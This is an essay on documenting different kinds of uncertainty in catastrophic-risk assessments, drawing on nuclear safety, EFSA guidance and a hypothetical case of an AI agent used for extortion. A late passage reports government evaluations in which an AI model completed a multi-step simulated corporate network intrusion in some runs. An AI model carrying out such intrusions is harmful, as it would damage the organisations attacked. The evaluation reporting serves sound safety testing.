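# Distinguishing kinds of uncertainty when documenting catastrophic-risk assessments

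## What a risk assessment can be uncertain about

A risk assessment is a structured judgement of what harm an activity could do, how likely that harm is and how severe it would be. Engineers have written them for nuclear power stations since the 1970s, and food-safety and climate bodies have their own traditions of risk assessment. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now write them when deciding whether to release a model. All these assessors have incomplete knowledge. Documenting uncertainty means writing down what they do not know, why they do not know it, and whether knowing it could change the decision.

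Uncertainty is part of the concept of risk. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of risk that combines the severity of an activity's consequences for something people value with the uncertainty about those consequences. Its example is hiring software, which by a common legal standard treats a group unfairly if it selects that group at less than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. Two programs may both have an expected ratio of 85%, but the one whose results vary more is over 60% more likely to fall below 80%, a difference that a reader who sees only the average would miss.

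Where somebody may cause harm on purpose, the assessors need a threat model, which is a written account of who or what (including the AI system itself) could cause the harm, by which steps, and with what help from an AI system. The steps matter because harm takes more than an AI system's capabilities. It also takes an attacker with a motive and a target with a weakness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) treats capabilities as sources of risk, not as risks in themselves. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for a causal scenario that runs from hazard to harm and an estimate of how likely and how damaging the harm is. In the uncertainty statement, the assessors record their doubts about the scenario and the estimate and explain how far the conclusion depends on them.

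### A hypothetical case

Suppose a developer has trained an AI agent, a system that carries out long computer tasks by itself, and must decide whether to release it. The threat model concerns criminal groups that would use the agent to break into company networks and extort money. The assessors expect 20 serious attempts a year. An attempt succeeds only if it passes three stages: the group gets into a network, gains enough control there to threaten the company, and makes the company pay. The case and all its figures are invented to illustrate methods and are not estimates of real crime.

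Jackson and colleagues describe a way of modelling such scenarios that combines the frequency of attempts, the probability that an attempt completes the chain, and the size of the harm. For the extortion case that gives

expected loss per year = 20 × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × L

where p₁ is the chance of passing the first stage, p₂ and p₃ are the chances of passing the second and third for an attempt that has got that far, and L is the average loss from a success. To find the agent's own contribution, which the field calls uplift, the assessors would make the calculation for a world without the agent and again for a world with it. Any term in the product may be doubtful. So may the decision to multiply these terms and no others.

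### Five kinds of doubt

*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) uses the example of a town behind a levee to separate chance from ignorance. The highest level the river will reach is subject to *aleatory uncertainty*, which comes from chance variation and remains even when the underlying rates are known. Hydrologists may have an excellent record of past floods and still be unable to say how high next year's will be. Assessors therefore need to give a rate, which is how often the water passes a given height over a stated period.

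The levee's strength, by contrast, has a definite value that the town doesn't know. This is *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from missing knowledge and which better evidence could reduce, provided it is the right kind of evidence. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty survives any amount of the data a system meets in ordinary use, yet disappears after one observation obtained in another way. Fifty more years of river gauge readings will not reveal what the levee is made of, but a few drilled samples might.

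Now suppose the engineers disagree about how levees fail. Some calculate as if the wall fails only when water flows over the top. Others think water seeps underneath and washes the soil out long before that. This is *model uncertainty*, doubt about whether the structure or argument behind an estimate is right. Measuring the wall's height more precisely won't settle it, so the assessment needs a second model. The dispute can wait if both models lead to the same decision. Otherwise the decision depends on the choice of model, and the assessors have to tell the reader so.

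Both groups may have thought only about high water, and neither calculation includes a barge that breaks loose and rams the wall. *Completeness uncertainty* is doubt about whether the assessment has left out scenarios or causes that matter. Fauriat (2026) notes in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* that whatever lies outside the model does not widen the error bars, because it is not in the calculation. The remedy is for people who did not draw up the first list to search more widely for scenarios.

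The nuclear industry treats model and completeness uncertainty as forms of epistemic uncertainty. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists them alongside parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the value of a quantity in an accepted model. An uncertainty statement needs to name them separately from parameter uncertainty because measuring the parameters better doesn't reduce either one.

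The last kind is *deep uncertainty*, in which the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The town faces it when choosing a height for a levee that must stand until 2100, because sea level will depend on emissions that nobody can forecast reliably, and the farmers and shopkeepers may not agree on which land most deserves protection. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) applies the term where there is little hope of consensus on the numbers. Lawrence, Haasnoot and Lempert (2020), in *Climate change*, objected to two climate researchers' proposal to give every future emissions scenario a single best-estimate probability, because it could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty. They prefer to look for responses common to many scenarios. For the town, that might be a modest levee on foundations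 broad enough to carry a higher one later, which does well under several models even if it is the best choice under none.

AI assessors face both deep uncertainty and completeness uncertainty, which are easy to confuse. *Dark Speculation* (2025) distinguishes between cases where people can list the possible events but cannot assign probabilities to them, which the economist Frank Knight described in 1921, and cases where no one has thought of some of the relevant events.

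### What "low risk, with uncertainty" leaves open

Suppose the developer's assessors conclude that the agent in the extortion case poses "low risk, with uncertainty". That phrase fits five different situations.

The assessors may have sound figures for all three stages and mean only that the number of successes varies by chance from year to year. If one attempt in ten succeeded, the average would be two successes a year, but some years would bring none and a few would bring five or more. Further tests of the agent would not reduce this variation, so the developer has to decide whether it can accept the bad years.

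Or they may have tested the agent only on small practice networks, so their estimate of the chance of passing the second stage is close to a guess. A trial on a realistic network could resolve this uncertainty, and it may be worth delaying the release by a month to run one.

Even if the figures are right, multiplying them may be the wrong way to combine them. The formula fixes the number of attempts at 20. But if the agent makes attempts cheap, the proceeds of one success could pay for many more, and if successes make the news, companies may strengthen their defences and the number of successes may fall. Jackson and colleagues list this kind of feedback among the things that existing assessment methods handle badly. The developer should ask for a second calculation that includes it, to see whether the risk is still rated "low".

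The phrase might also come from assessors who considered only extortion. Even if their estimate were exactly right, the developer would still know nothing about other crimes the agent makes easier. "Low" would then describe the list of scenarios more than the agent. Jackson and colleagues think the danger of an incomplete list is greater for AI than for reactors or aircraft, because a general-purpose system working in open-ended surroundings can fail in ways that nobody can fully list beforehand.

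Finally, the assessors may have disagreed with each other, for example about how criminals will behave once they have the agent, or about how to weigh victims' losses against the benefits of defenders using the same tool. "Low" is then a compromise, or the view of whoever wrote the assessment. More testing might not bring the assessors closer to agreement. The developer would do better to look for an option they can all accept, such as releasing the agent to a limited group of vetted customers and keeping the right to withdraw access.

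So the same few words could support releasing the agent, delaying it, recalculating, searching further or releasing it in stages. Such vagueness is common. Wilson and colleagues reviewed studies of hiring software and found that three-quarters of the results had no estimate of variability. According to Jackson and colleagues, writers on catastrophic AI risk tend to convey uncertainty through narrative or a range of scenarios and seldom model it explicitly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists how to present usable risk estimates while representing their uncertainty faithfully as an unsolved problem.

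### Walker's scheme and its critics

The best-known system for classifying uncertainty comes from environmental policy. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) counts any departure from complete deterministic knowledge as uncertainty and classifies each case along three dimensions.

| Dimension | What it records | Classes | In the extortion case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Where in the model the doubt arises | Context (the boundary of the problem); model structure and technical errors; inputs; parameters; the outcome, where the others accumulate | Whether to consider crimes other than extortion (context); the number of attempts (input); the chance of passing a stage (parameter) |
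| Level | How far knowledge falls short | Statistical uncertainty; scenario uncertainty; recognised ignorance | A measured success rate with a margin of error; several possible reactions by criminals, with no probabilities; no idea how such groups adopt new tools |
| Nature | Why the doubt exists | Epistemic; variability (their word for aleatory) | Too few tests; good and bad years |

The levels of uncertainty that an assessor can report lie between perfect knowledge, which nobody attains, and total ignorance, in which people do not know that they do not know. Walker and colleagues warn that assessors who discuss only statistical uncertainty, the first level, have assumed, usually without saying so, that the model's relationships are roughly right and that its data represent the situation at hand. If either assumption fails, the deeper uncertainty deserves more attention than the margin of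 error. The level of uncertainty should also shape the plan. Captain Cook could plan his voyage round the world years ahead, while Lewis and Clark, crossing a part of North America unknown to them, expected forks in the road but could not say where they would be.

The table also shows why the five kinds overlap: they describe different aspects of uncertainty. "Aleatory" and "epistemic" describe its nature, "model uncertainty" refers to its location, and "deep uncertainty" mostly concerns its level. Completeness uncertainty involves both context and ignorance.

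The scheme's main weakness is that its categories overlap. Walker and colleagues accept that one doubt may belong in several categories and that how to divide it among them will not always be clear. The input of 20 attempts a year, for example, has both natures and at least two levels, because the number varies by chance, the records behind it are poor since some victims keep quiet, and nobody has seen how criminals would respond to this agent. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) argues that the same source of uncertainty may be aleatory (due to chance) in one model and epistemic (due to ignorance) in another, and for a single toss of a coin that may or may not be fair, the two combine into one doubt about heads or tails.

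Maxim and van der Sluijs (2011), in *Quality in environmental science for policy*, complained of "different and incompatible uncertainty classifications", most of which concentrate on quantities and neglect the qualitative matters that tend to decide policy disputes. For example, *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* uses "model uncertainty" as another name for all epistemic uncertainty, while the NRC uses it for one part of epistemic uncertainty. For Walker and colleagues, who included van der Sluijs, it is a location of uncertainty that includes software bugs. Walker and colleagues also report "ontological uncertainty" as a synonym for natural variability, but Fauriat uses it to mean that the analyst may have chosen the wrong variables.

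Norton, Brown and Mysiak (2006), in *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?*, raised the more practical objection that classifying an uncertainty does not tell an analyst which method to apply next. They added that the categories cannot always be treated separately, because uncertainties about inputs, parameters and structure interact and their effects may not add up. Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues (2006), in *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"*, agreed about the interactions and conceded that their broad definitions make the scheme difficult to use consistently. When they tried it on the risks of genetically modified crops, the experts' opinions on the uncertainties diverged widely. Without precise shared definitions, it was hard to tell whether the experts disagreed about the crops or understood the terms differently. They defended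 the scheme as a checklist that makes assessors less likely to overlook an important uncertainty and helps them talk to people from other fields.

That defence is good enough for a team searching its own threat model for gaps, but not for a reader comparing two developers' assessments, since each developer may have put different things in the same category. Assessors who use the scheme therefore have to state their definitions, allow one uncertainty to appear in several categories, and note beside each entry what would address it. For the 20 attempts, these notes would list a yearly rate with its spread, better records of unreported cases, and a set of scenarios for how criminals might adopt an agent they do not yet have.

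## A procedure already in use: the European Food Safety Authority's guidance of 2018

Norton, Brown and Mysiak complained that categorising an uncertainty does not show an analyst what to do next. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), the European Union agency that gives scientific advice on food and on animal and plant health, has a procedure that does. *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018) sets it out in 39 pages for the panels of scientists who write EFSA's assessments. A much longer companion opinion, *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (Benford, Halldorsson and colleagues, 2018), explains the reasoning.

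### Why no panel may skip it

EFSA's panels may choose their own methods of uncertainty analysis, but every assessment must name the sources of uncertainty they found and state the combined effect on the conclusion. EFSA tested a draft of the guidance for a year, with every panel and unit applying it to at least one assessment, and heard suggestions that some kinds of work should be exempt. Its Scientific Committee disagreed, arguing that a panel cannot weigh evidence without asking how good it is, and that the officials who receive an assessment need to know how far to rely on it. EU food law also obliges EFSA to work transparently. A panel short of time does not need an exemption because it can do a shorter analysis, and a panel that must answer yes or no can still do so once it has agreed with the officials how certain it has to be.

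Benford and colleagues also argue, more generally, that when people put a question to EFSA, their uncertainty about the answer must matter. If it made no difference to what they did next, they could save the money and guess. This argument is less convincing where the law obliges officials to ask, whatever they already believe. Even then, somebody has to decide how far to rely on the answer.

According to EFSA's *New uncertainty approach to make advice 'more transparent and robust'*, the trial showed that assessors in areas like plant health were already doing explicit uncertainty analysis and the officials who used their work found it helpful. In areas without that habit, the trial gave EFSA a clearer idea of how to adapt the method. EFSA was judging its own project, and the praise comes from a field that already used the practice, so this is weak evidence that newcomers would benefit as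 much. The trial did improve the guidance. After a workshop at the end of the year, EFSA moved the theory into the companion opinion and kept the guidance short.

EFSA planned to apply the guidance to general scientific questions from autumn 2018, after renewing its panels, and to extend it to regulated products such as pesticides and food additives afterwards, drawing on that experience. The later *Guidance on risk assessment of nanomaterials* applies the same principles to very small engineered particles in food and animal feed. It states without qualification that EFSA requires assessors to quantify uncertainties, whereas the 2018 guidance lets a panel leave some uncertainties unquantified under certain conditions.

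### What counts as uncertainty, and how much work it deserves

Benford and colleagues use "uncertainty" for "all types of limitations in available knowledge" that affect which answers to a question are possible and how probable each one is. "Available" means available to the assessors within their time and budget. Uncertainty in this sense depends on who is assessing and when, so two panels can examine the same chemical and properly report different uncertainties. A panel that runs out of time before reading a relevant study is more uncertain than one that has read it.

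Differences between people, such as how much fish each person eats, count as variation, not uncertainty. But the average amount is a single figure that a panel may not know. Assessors therefore state their uncertainty about the average, or about the intake that 95% of people stay below.

The amount of work depends on the kind of assessment. In a standardised assessment, often of a product that a company wants to sell, the panel follows a fixed procedure with built-in allowances for uncertainty. For example, toxicologists commonly apply a safety factor of 100 to cover differences between animals and people and among people. The panel only needs to look for problems that the allowances do not cover, such as a study that departed from the prescribed method. If it finds none, it reports that it checked and does no further uncertainty analysis.

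For that shortcut to work, whoever designed the standard procedure must already have estimated the probability that it would protect people adequately across the whole class of products, and officials must have accepted that probability. In the companion opinion, Benford and colleagues acknowledge that many of EFSA's procedures developed over time and are accepted by convention.

Where no standard procedure fits, the assessment is case-specific and the panel goes through the full sequence described below. In an urgent assessment, the panel lists the uncertainties it can find in the time available and judges them all in one step. Its conclusion has to allow for the uncertainty added by working quickly.

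### From a question to a probability

The assessors need a question with a definite answer. Benford and colleagues suggest describing a study that would settle it, even if nobody could carry the study out. For example, the average body weight of everyone in the EU at noon today is well defined, although nobody could weigh them all at once. Another test, from the companion opinion, is whether two people could bet on the answer and agree afterwards who had won. They could bet on the score of a football match but not on whether it will be a good game. Assessors should check the question word by word and replace terms such as "high", "safe" and "negligible".

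In the extortion case from the previous section, "Is the agent dangerous?" fails this test. "Will criminal groups using the agent extort money from more than three companies in the year after its release?" passes, even though some victims will hide that they paid.

The assessors then list the uncertainties. They check their inputs for inaccurate measurements, small samples, missing studies, and evidence from one setting applied to another. They also check their methods for omitted factors, fixed values used for things that vary, links between parts of the calculation, and reliance on expert judgement. EFSA supplies checklists for both to help assessors find uncertainties, and warns them not to spend long deciding which heading an uncertainty belongs under. This advice avoids much of the trouble that Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues had when experts understood the categories differently.

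If the list of uncertainties is long, the assessors need to prioritise them. An uncertainty deserves separate treatment if it is large and the conclusion is sensitive to it. A rough scale of high, medium and low is enough for this early sorting, and EFSA mentions NUSAP, a notation for qualifying numbers, as one way to do it. The assessors can judge the smaller uncertainties together at the end.

For those they treat separately, they give probabilities, from data where they have them and from expert judgement where they do not. An exact figure is unnecessary. EFSA adapted the following scale from one that the UN's climate panel uses:

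| Probability | Term |
|---|---|
| 0–1% | Almost impossible |
| 1–5% | Extremely unlikely |
| 5–10% | Very unlikely |
| 10–33% | Unlikely |
| 33–66% | About as likely as not |
| 66–90% | Likely |
| 90–95% | Very likely |
| 95–99% | Extremely likely |
| 99–100% | Almost certain |

The guidance also includes the term "more likely than not" for any probability above 50%. Experts choose a numerical range, not a word, and whenever the word appears in print, the range must appear beside it. They may combine bands or use a range of their own. An expert who is unsure how to choose can start with the full range from 0 to 100% and rule out the parts that the evidence makes implausible.

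The scale measures how sure the assessors are, not how often something happens. A panel could use "Unlikely (10–33%)" for the probability that more than 1% of consumers will fall ill, but must not use it to mean that between 10% and 33% of them will.

### Combining the parts

A panel can combine its uncertainties by discussing them and agreeing on an overall probability. Benford and colleagues prefer calculation where it is possible, because experiments have shown that people are poor at combining probabilities in their heads. The calculation can be very simple. Suppose a panel wants to know how much of a contaminant people take in from a food. It judges that the concentration has a less than 10% chance of exceeding 10 mg per kilogram, and that consumption has a less than 5% chance of exceeding 0.2 kg a day. If neither exceeds its limit, intake is at most 10 × 0.2 = 2 mg a day. Intake can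 therefore exceed 2 mg a day only if at least one of the two exceeds its limit, and the chance of that is less than 10% + 5% = 15%.

This method, called probability bounds analysis, works whether or not the two quantities are independent. If the panel knew they were independent, it could lower the bound in this example by only half a percentage point, to 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5%. With many inputs the sum grows, and the bound may be too loose to use. The panel can then choose different limits or work with full probability distributions, which takes more expertise.

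The same calculation applies to the extortion question. The number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose the assessors give less than a 10% probability to more than 30 attempts in the year, and less than 5% to a success rate above one in ten. If both judgements are sound, the probability of more than three successes is less than 15%. This holds even if a high success rate attracts more criminals, a connection that the fixed figure of 20 attempts left out.

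Some uncertainties nearly always remain outside the calculation, including doubts about its structure. Benford and colleagues offer two ways to account for them. The panel can adjust the calculated probability by judgement, which is quick, but people tend to stay too close to a number they have already seen. Or it can judge the remaining uncertainties separately and combine that judgement with the first result in another calculation. The guidance recommends that assessors who use the quicker method discuss what might justify a larger adjustment before deciding how much to adjust.

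### What the panel cannot put a number on

When assessors know of an uncertainty but have no idea how much it matters, they must report it next to the overall probability and state what they assumed about it. The probability holds only under those assumptions. If they state no assumption, they have still made one, usually that the uncertainty has no effect. They must also explain where the uncertainty arises, why they could not quantify it and what might reduce it.

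Assessors may not describe an uncertainty they have left out of the overall probability as likely, unlikely, large, minor or negligible. Benford and colleagues reason that an assessor who can call an effect minor has judged its size, and should therefore include it in the overall probability, at least roughly. An assessor who cannot judge its size has no basis for the word. "Negligible" also implies that the effect is small enough to accept, which is for decision-makers to settle.

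In the extortion case, the assessors might be unable to judge what happens when criminals combine the agent with other companies' tools. They could write that the 15% bound assumes criminals use the agent alone, and that the assessors do not know how other tools would change the bound. They could not write that other tools are unlikely to make much difference, because readers would take that for a finding.

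EFSA had already handled such an uncertainty in this way in a 2008 statement on melamine, an industrial chemical that had got into food. In one high-consumption scenario, people would take in more than the tolerable daily amount. EFSA added that it did not know whether that scenario could occur in Europe, so an official reading the statement knew what to investigate.

The panel has to call its assessment inconclusive when the experts cannot rule out any part of the probability scale from 0 to 100%. It must also do so when the law or the officials require an unqualified yes or no and the probability falls short of "practical certainty", the level that the officials accept as close enough to certain for the decision. If a conclusion depends on an assumption whose probability nobody can judge, Benford and colleagues tell assessors to consider whether the conclusion is fit to serve as advice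 or whether they should report that they cannot conclude.

The rule covers only the uncertainties that a panel has identified. EFSA does not ask panels to warn about unknown unknowns in each report, because all science is subject to them, and decision-makers should already know this. Reports therefore record completeness uncertainty only as the factors that assessors know they left out.

### How assessors have applied it

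*BSE risk posed by ruminant collagen and gelatine derived from bones*, an opinion on BSE (mad cow disease), follows the 2018 guidance. It models how much infectivity would remain in gelatine made from the bones of one infected adult animal, and gives the result as a spread of values instead of a single figure. The opinion then lists the sources of uncertainty that the model does not cover, with the expected effect of each. The assessors agreed as a group on an overall answer that took these into account, and reported it as a numerical range from the scale followed by the matching words.

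The calculation supplied part of the answer, and a consensus among experts supplied the rest. The *Scientific report on the analysis of the 2‐year compulsory intensified monitoring* of atypical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, relied even more on judgement. It states that the experts agreed on their probability ranges after discussing the data and the weaknesses of the analysis, and did not derive them by precise calculation. An outside scientist could rerun a model, but would need the list of uncertainties and the group's reasons to check a consensus, which is why EFSA insists on a record of both.

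Readers outside the panels need the result in a form they can follow. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) covers eight ways of expressing uncertainty. EFSA tried out the advice by drafting messages and choosing graphics for its own real assessments. It acknowledges that some of the advice rests partly or wholly on expert judgement, because research does not cover every aspect of the subject, and lists the basis for each point in an appendix.

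### The charge of false precision

People who commented on the drafts raised many objections to giving numbers. The most serious is that a number makes the experts seem to know more than they do. A panel with little evidence will still produce a probability if the rules call for one, and readers may trust it as much as a measured rate.

Benford and colleagues reply that experts who find their judgement too precise should give a less precise one, for example a wider range. They also point out that withholding the number does not prevent somebody else from choosing one. Suppose a panel estimates that people are exposed to 10 units of a substance, sets the safe dose at 20, and adds that both figures are uncertain. An official who approves the substance has in effect decided that the uncertainty is too small for exposure to exceed the safe dose. The panel is better placed to make that judgement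 because it knows the evidence better.

This is a good argument against vague wording but a weaker defence of any particular number, because the need for someone to judge does not mean the panel will judge well. Widening a range helps only if the experts have some sense of how much they do not know, and the guidance lists overconfidence among the biases that affect expert judgement. EFSA has methods for interviewing experts that should reduce these biases. A better check would be to compare a panel's past ranges with what later proved true, which requires a supply of similar questions whose answers eventually become known.

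The 2018 guidance sides with those who think every uncertainty can have a probability, but it does not press experts for a number once they admit to having no idea. This works only if experts feel free to admit it. An organisation that treats an inconclusive result as a failure will get numbers even from experts who have no idea.

### What an AI developer could take over

Most of the steps also apply outside food safety. A developer's assessors can ask a question that has a definite answer, search their inputs and methods for weak points, and calculate a bound from a few rough judgements. Adopting the rule on unquantified uncertainties would take them almost no effort. It would stop them from admitting that nobody has studied an effect and then calling it small.

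EFSA's shortcut for standardised assessments is harder to apply to AI models. EFSA assesses many similar products, so it can study a procedure once and then rely on it for years. Running the same tests on each new model is not enough to make an assessment standardised in EFSA's sense. Someone would also have to estimate the probability that a model which passes is safe enough, for a class of models that includes the next one, and new models may have abilities that the tests were not designed to find. Until someone has done that work, a developer should do a case-specific assessment of each major release, with the full analysis.

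The division of roles is harder to reproduce. For pesticide approvals, a company applies, EFSA assesses, and the European Commission and the member states decide. A developer that assesses its own model does all three jobs. EFSA assumes in its rules that decision-makers outside the panel set the level of practical certainty, and Benford and colleagues think it helps if they do this before the assessment starts. A developer can imitate this by having people outside the assessment team set the required probability in writing before any results arrive, though those people will still work for the company that wants to release the model.

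EFSA also has standing panels, whose members must declare their interests and stay out of discussions where they have a conflict of interest. Members who disagree can record a minority opinion. A developer's employees all have an interest in its success, so the nearest equivalent would be a group of outside experts with access to the evidence and the right to publish a dissent.

The probability scale would need changing as well. Its lowest band, "almost impossible", runs from 0 to 1%, which suits most questions about food. For a threat that could kill thousands of people, that band would cover both a chance of one in 200 and a chance of one in a million, which call for very different decisions. EFSA lets assessors use narrower ranges where they can justify them, but a developer's experts would then have to tell one in a thousand from one in a hundred thousand for events that may never have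 happened.

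## Separating chance from lack of knowledge

EFSA tells its experts not to confuse how sure they are of something with how often it happens. Nuclear engineers faced the same confusion four decades earlier, when they tried to estimate how often reactors would have accidents that nobody had yet seen. Nuclear assessors still use the method those engineers settled on.

### The probability of a frequency

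The US nuclear regulator published its Reactor Safety Study in 1975. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study was the first to use fault trees and event trees on a large scale to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. In a fault tree, engineers start from an unwanted event, such as damage to the reactor core, and work back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. In an event tree, they start from a first failure, such as a loss of coolant, and follow it forward, branching wherever a safety system could work or fail. The study's best-known results were risk curves, which plot how often to expect an accident that kills at least a given number of people.

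The Lewis Committee reviewed the study in 1978, and its main criticism concerned the uncertainty of those curves. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, add that whenever analysts present a risk curve, somebody asks how confident they are in it. The question is awkward if a probability already expresses the analysts' confidence, because they then seem to be saying how confident they are in their confidence.

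Kaplan and Garrick distinguish *frequency* from *probability*. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, even imagined ones, such as running the same plant for millions of years and counting the accidents. A probability describes a state of knowledge. They explain its meaning with an imagined basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. Someone who gives a horse a 0.632 probability of winning is as confident of a win as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. Analysts can then give probabilities for a frequency, for example by saying they are 90% sure that a certain kind of accident happens no more than once in 10,000 years.

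Kaplan and Garrick illustrated the difference between chance and lack of knowledge with a coin. A person can give the chance of heads on the next toss as one number, but to predict the share of heads in 10,000 tosses, they have to give a range of possible shares and a probability for each. The probability-weighted average of those shares is the chance of heads on the next toss, but nobody can recover the range from that average. For a reactor, Kaplan and Garrick therefore wanted a family of risk curves, each labelled with a level of confidence, and warned that reducing the family to a single number loses a great deal of information.

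The NRC's lecture slides *Uncertainty and Uncertainties* follow this convention. They treat the number of times a safety valve works before it fails as a matter of chance, and the valve's true failure rate as a matter of knowledge. Industry records in the slides show that some components' failure rates are known much more precisely than others'. Explosive valves had failed in 3 of 713 trials and emergency diesel generators in 214 of 75,452, both well under 1%. But a 95% interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.1% to 1.2% for the valves, and only from 0.25% to 0.32% for the generators.

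### Twenty attempts with a shared unknown

In the extortion case, suppose the assessors know that each of the 20 attempts has a 0.1 chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so the chance of at least one success is 88%. The chance of five or more is 4%.

Now suppose the assessors do not know the rate. Nearly all the target companies run the same security product, and nobody has tested whether the agent can get past it. If it can, each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success; otherwise, every attempt will fail. The assessors think these two cases are equally likely, so the average rate is still 0.1 and the expected number of successes is still 2. But the chance of at least one success falls to 49%, because there is a 50% chance that the rate is zero, and the chance of five or more rises to 19%.

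The extreme years become more likely because all 20 attempts depend on the same unknown, which is whether the agent can beat the product. If the product stops one attempt, it stops them all. If each company had run a different product, and the agent had a separate even chance of being able to beat each one, the products it could beat and those it couldn't would mostly have balanced out.

| What the assessors believe | Expected successes | At least one | Five or more | Variance |
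|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is 0.1 | 2 | 88% | 4% | 1.8 |
| The rate is 0 or 0.2, the same for every attempt | 2 | 49% | 19% | 5.6 |
| The rate is 0 or 0.2, separately for each attempt | 2 | 88% | 4% | 1.8 |

Missing knowledge can make random events depend on one another, and analysts who model it as the wrong kind of uncertainty may not notice. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, think this is a more important reason to separate chance from lack of knowledge than knowing which uncertainties an analyst could reduce.

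The last column of the table comes from the law of total variance. If N is the number of successes and q the success rate, then

Var(N) = E[Var(N | q)] + Var(E[N | q])

The first term on the right measures chance, which is the variance that would remain if the assessors knew the rate, averaged over the rates they think possible. The second term measures missing knowledge, which is how much the expected number of successes varies across those rates. With a known rate of 0.1, the chance term is 20 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.8 and the knowledge term is zero. With the shared unknown, the chance term is the average of 0 and 20 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2, which is 1.6. The expected number of successes is either 0 or 4, each 2 away from the average, so the knowledge term is 2² = 4. Missing knowledge therefore accounts for 4 of the total variance of 5.6, or 71%.

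With 200 attempts, the terms would be 16 and 400, and lack of knowledge would account for 96% of the total. More attempts average out chance but do not reduce uncertainty about a factor common to all of them.

### Two loops

Few real threat models are simple enough to work out by hand, so assessors simulate them. In a two-level simulation, an outer loop draws a value for everything the assessors do not know, here the success rate. An inner loop holds that value fixed, simulates many years with 20 attempts each, and records how often five or more succeed. The outer loop then draws a new rate, and the inner loop runs again. With 1,000 outer draws and 10,000 simulated years for each, the simulation produces 1,000 estimates of the chance of five or more successes in a year, one for each sampled state of the world. These estimates correspond to Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves.

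In the extortion case, about half the estimates would be zero and the other half close to 37%. Suppose the developer will release the agent only if the chance of five or more successes in a year is below 10%. If assessors put the average rate of 0.1 into the formula, they report 4%, and the developer releases the agent. If they instead calculate the chance at each of the two rates and average the results, they report 19%, and the developer holds it back. The 19% is the right probability given what they know, but it doesn't show that the chance is either zero or 37%. A developer who saw both figures would test the agent against the security product before deciding.

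*On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) warns that a two-level simulation may also mislead readers about the lower and upper bounds on a probability. Someone told that the chance lies "between 0 and 37%" might wrongly suppose that any value in between is possible, or that the assessors have no overall probability. The assessment should print their overall probability, 19%, along with the two outer values, which show where it comes from.

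*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that the source of the uncertainty might be irrelevant to someone who must make a decision. A single attempt has a 0.1 chance of success whether or not the rate is known. A developer that had to decide today, and cared only about the expected number of victims, would get the same answer from every row of the table. The source matters when many successes in one year would do disproportionate harm, for instance by overwhelming the specialists who help companies recover, or when there is still time to gather evidence.

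### Ten runs on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that it would take humans 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed it before. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10.

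The runs start with the attacker already inside the network, so in the extortion case they are evidence about the second stage, in which the attacker gains enough control to threaten the company. Some of the uncertainty comes from chance, since the same model with the same settings completes one run and fails the next. The rest comes from not knowing the underlying completion rate, because ten runs are too few to estimate it precisely.

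Statisticians have an exact method for putting a 95% interval around a model's success rate. If the model finishes 3 of 10 runs, the lower end of the interval is the rate at which it would finish three or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would finish three or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

| Result | Exact 95% interval for the completion rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (April) | 7% to 65% |
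| 6 of 10 (May) | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 (hypothetical) | 21% to 40% |

The intervals for April and May overlap a great deal. If the two checkpoints had the same success rate, a gap of three or more successes between them would still arise by chance 37% of the time, given nine successes in 20 runs. The completion counts are therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better at this task. AISI had other grounds for calling it stronger, since it also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before.

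Doubt about the rate also affects forecasts. In April, an assessor who took the 30% as exact would have given a 5% chance that the same checkpoint would finish six or more of its next ten runs. An assessor who treated every rate as equally plausible before the test and then updated on the 3 successes would have said 14%.

Both intervals describe what would happen if AISI repeated the same test on the same checkpoint many times. They don't cover the effect of changing the conditions that AISI held fixed. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens could expect a higher rate. Better prompting or tools might also raise it. But the network had no active defenders, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI therefore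 said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems.

Another thousand runs would shrink the interval to almost nothing but wouldn't reduce any of these doubts. An assessor who uses the result has to report the interval with the date and checkpoint, and list beside it how the test conditions differ from a real attack and whether each difference would probably raise or lower the rate. In a two-level simulation, the adjustment for live defenders belongs in the outer loop as a separate uncertain quantity, and its range may well be wider than that of the completion rate.

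### Does the line depend on who draws it?

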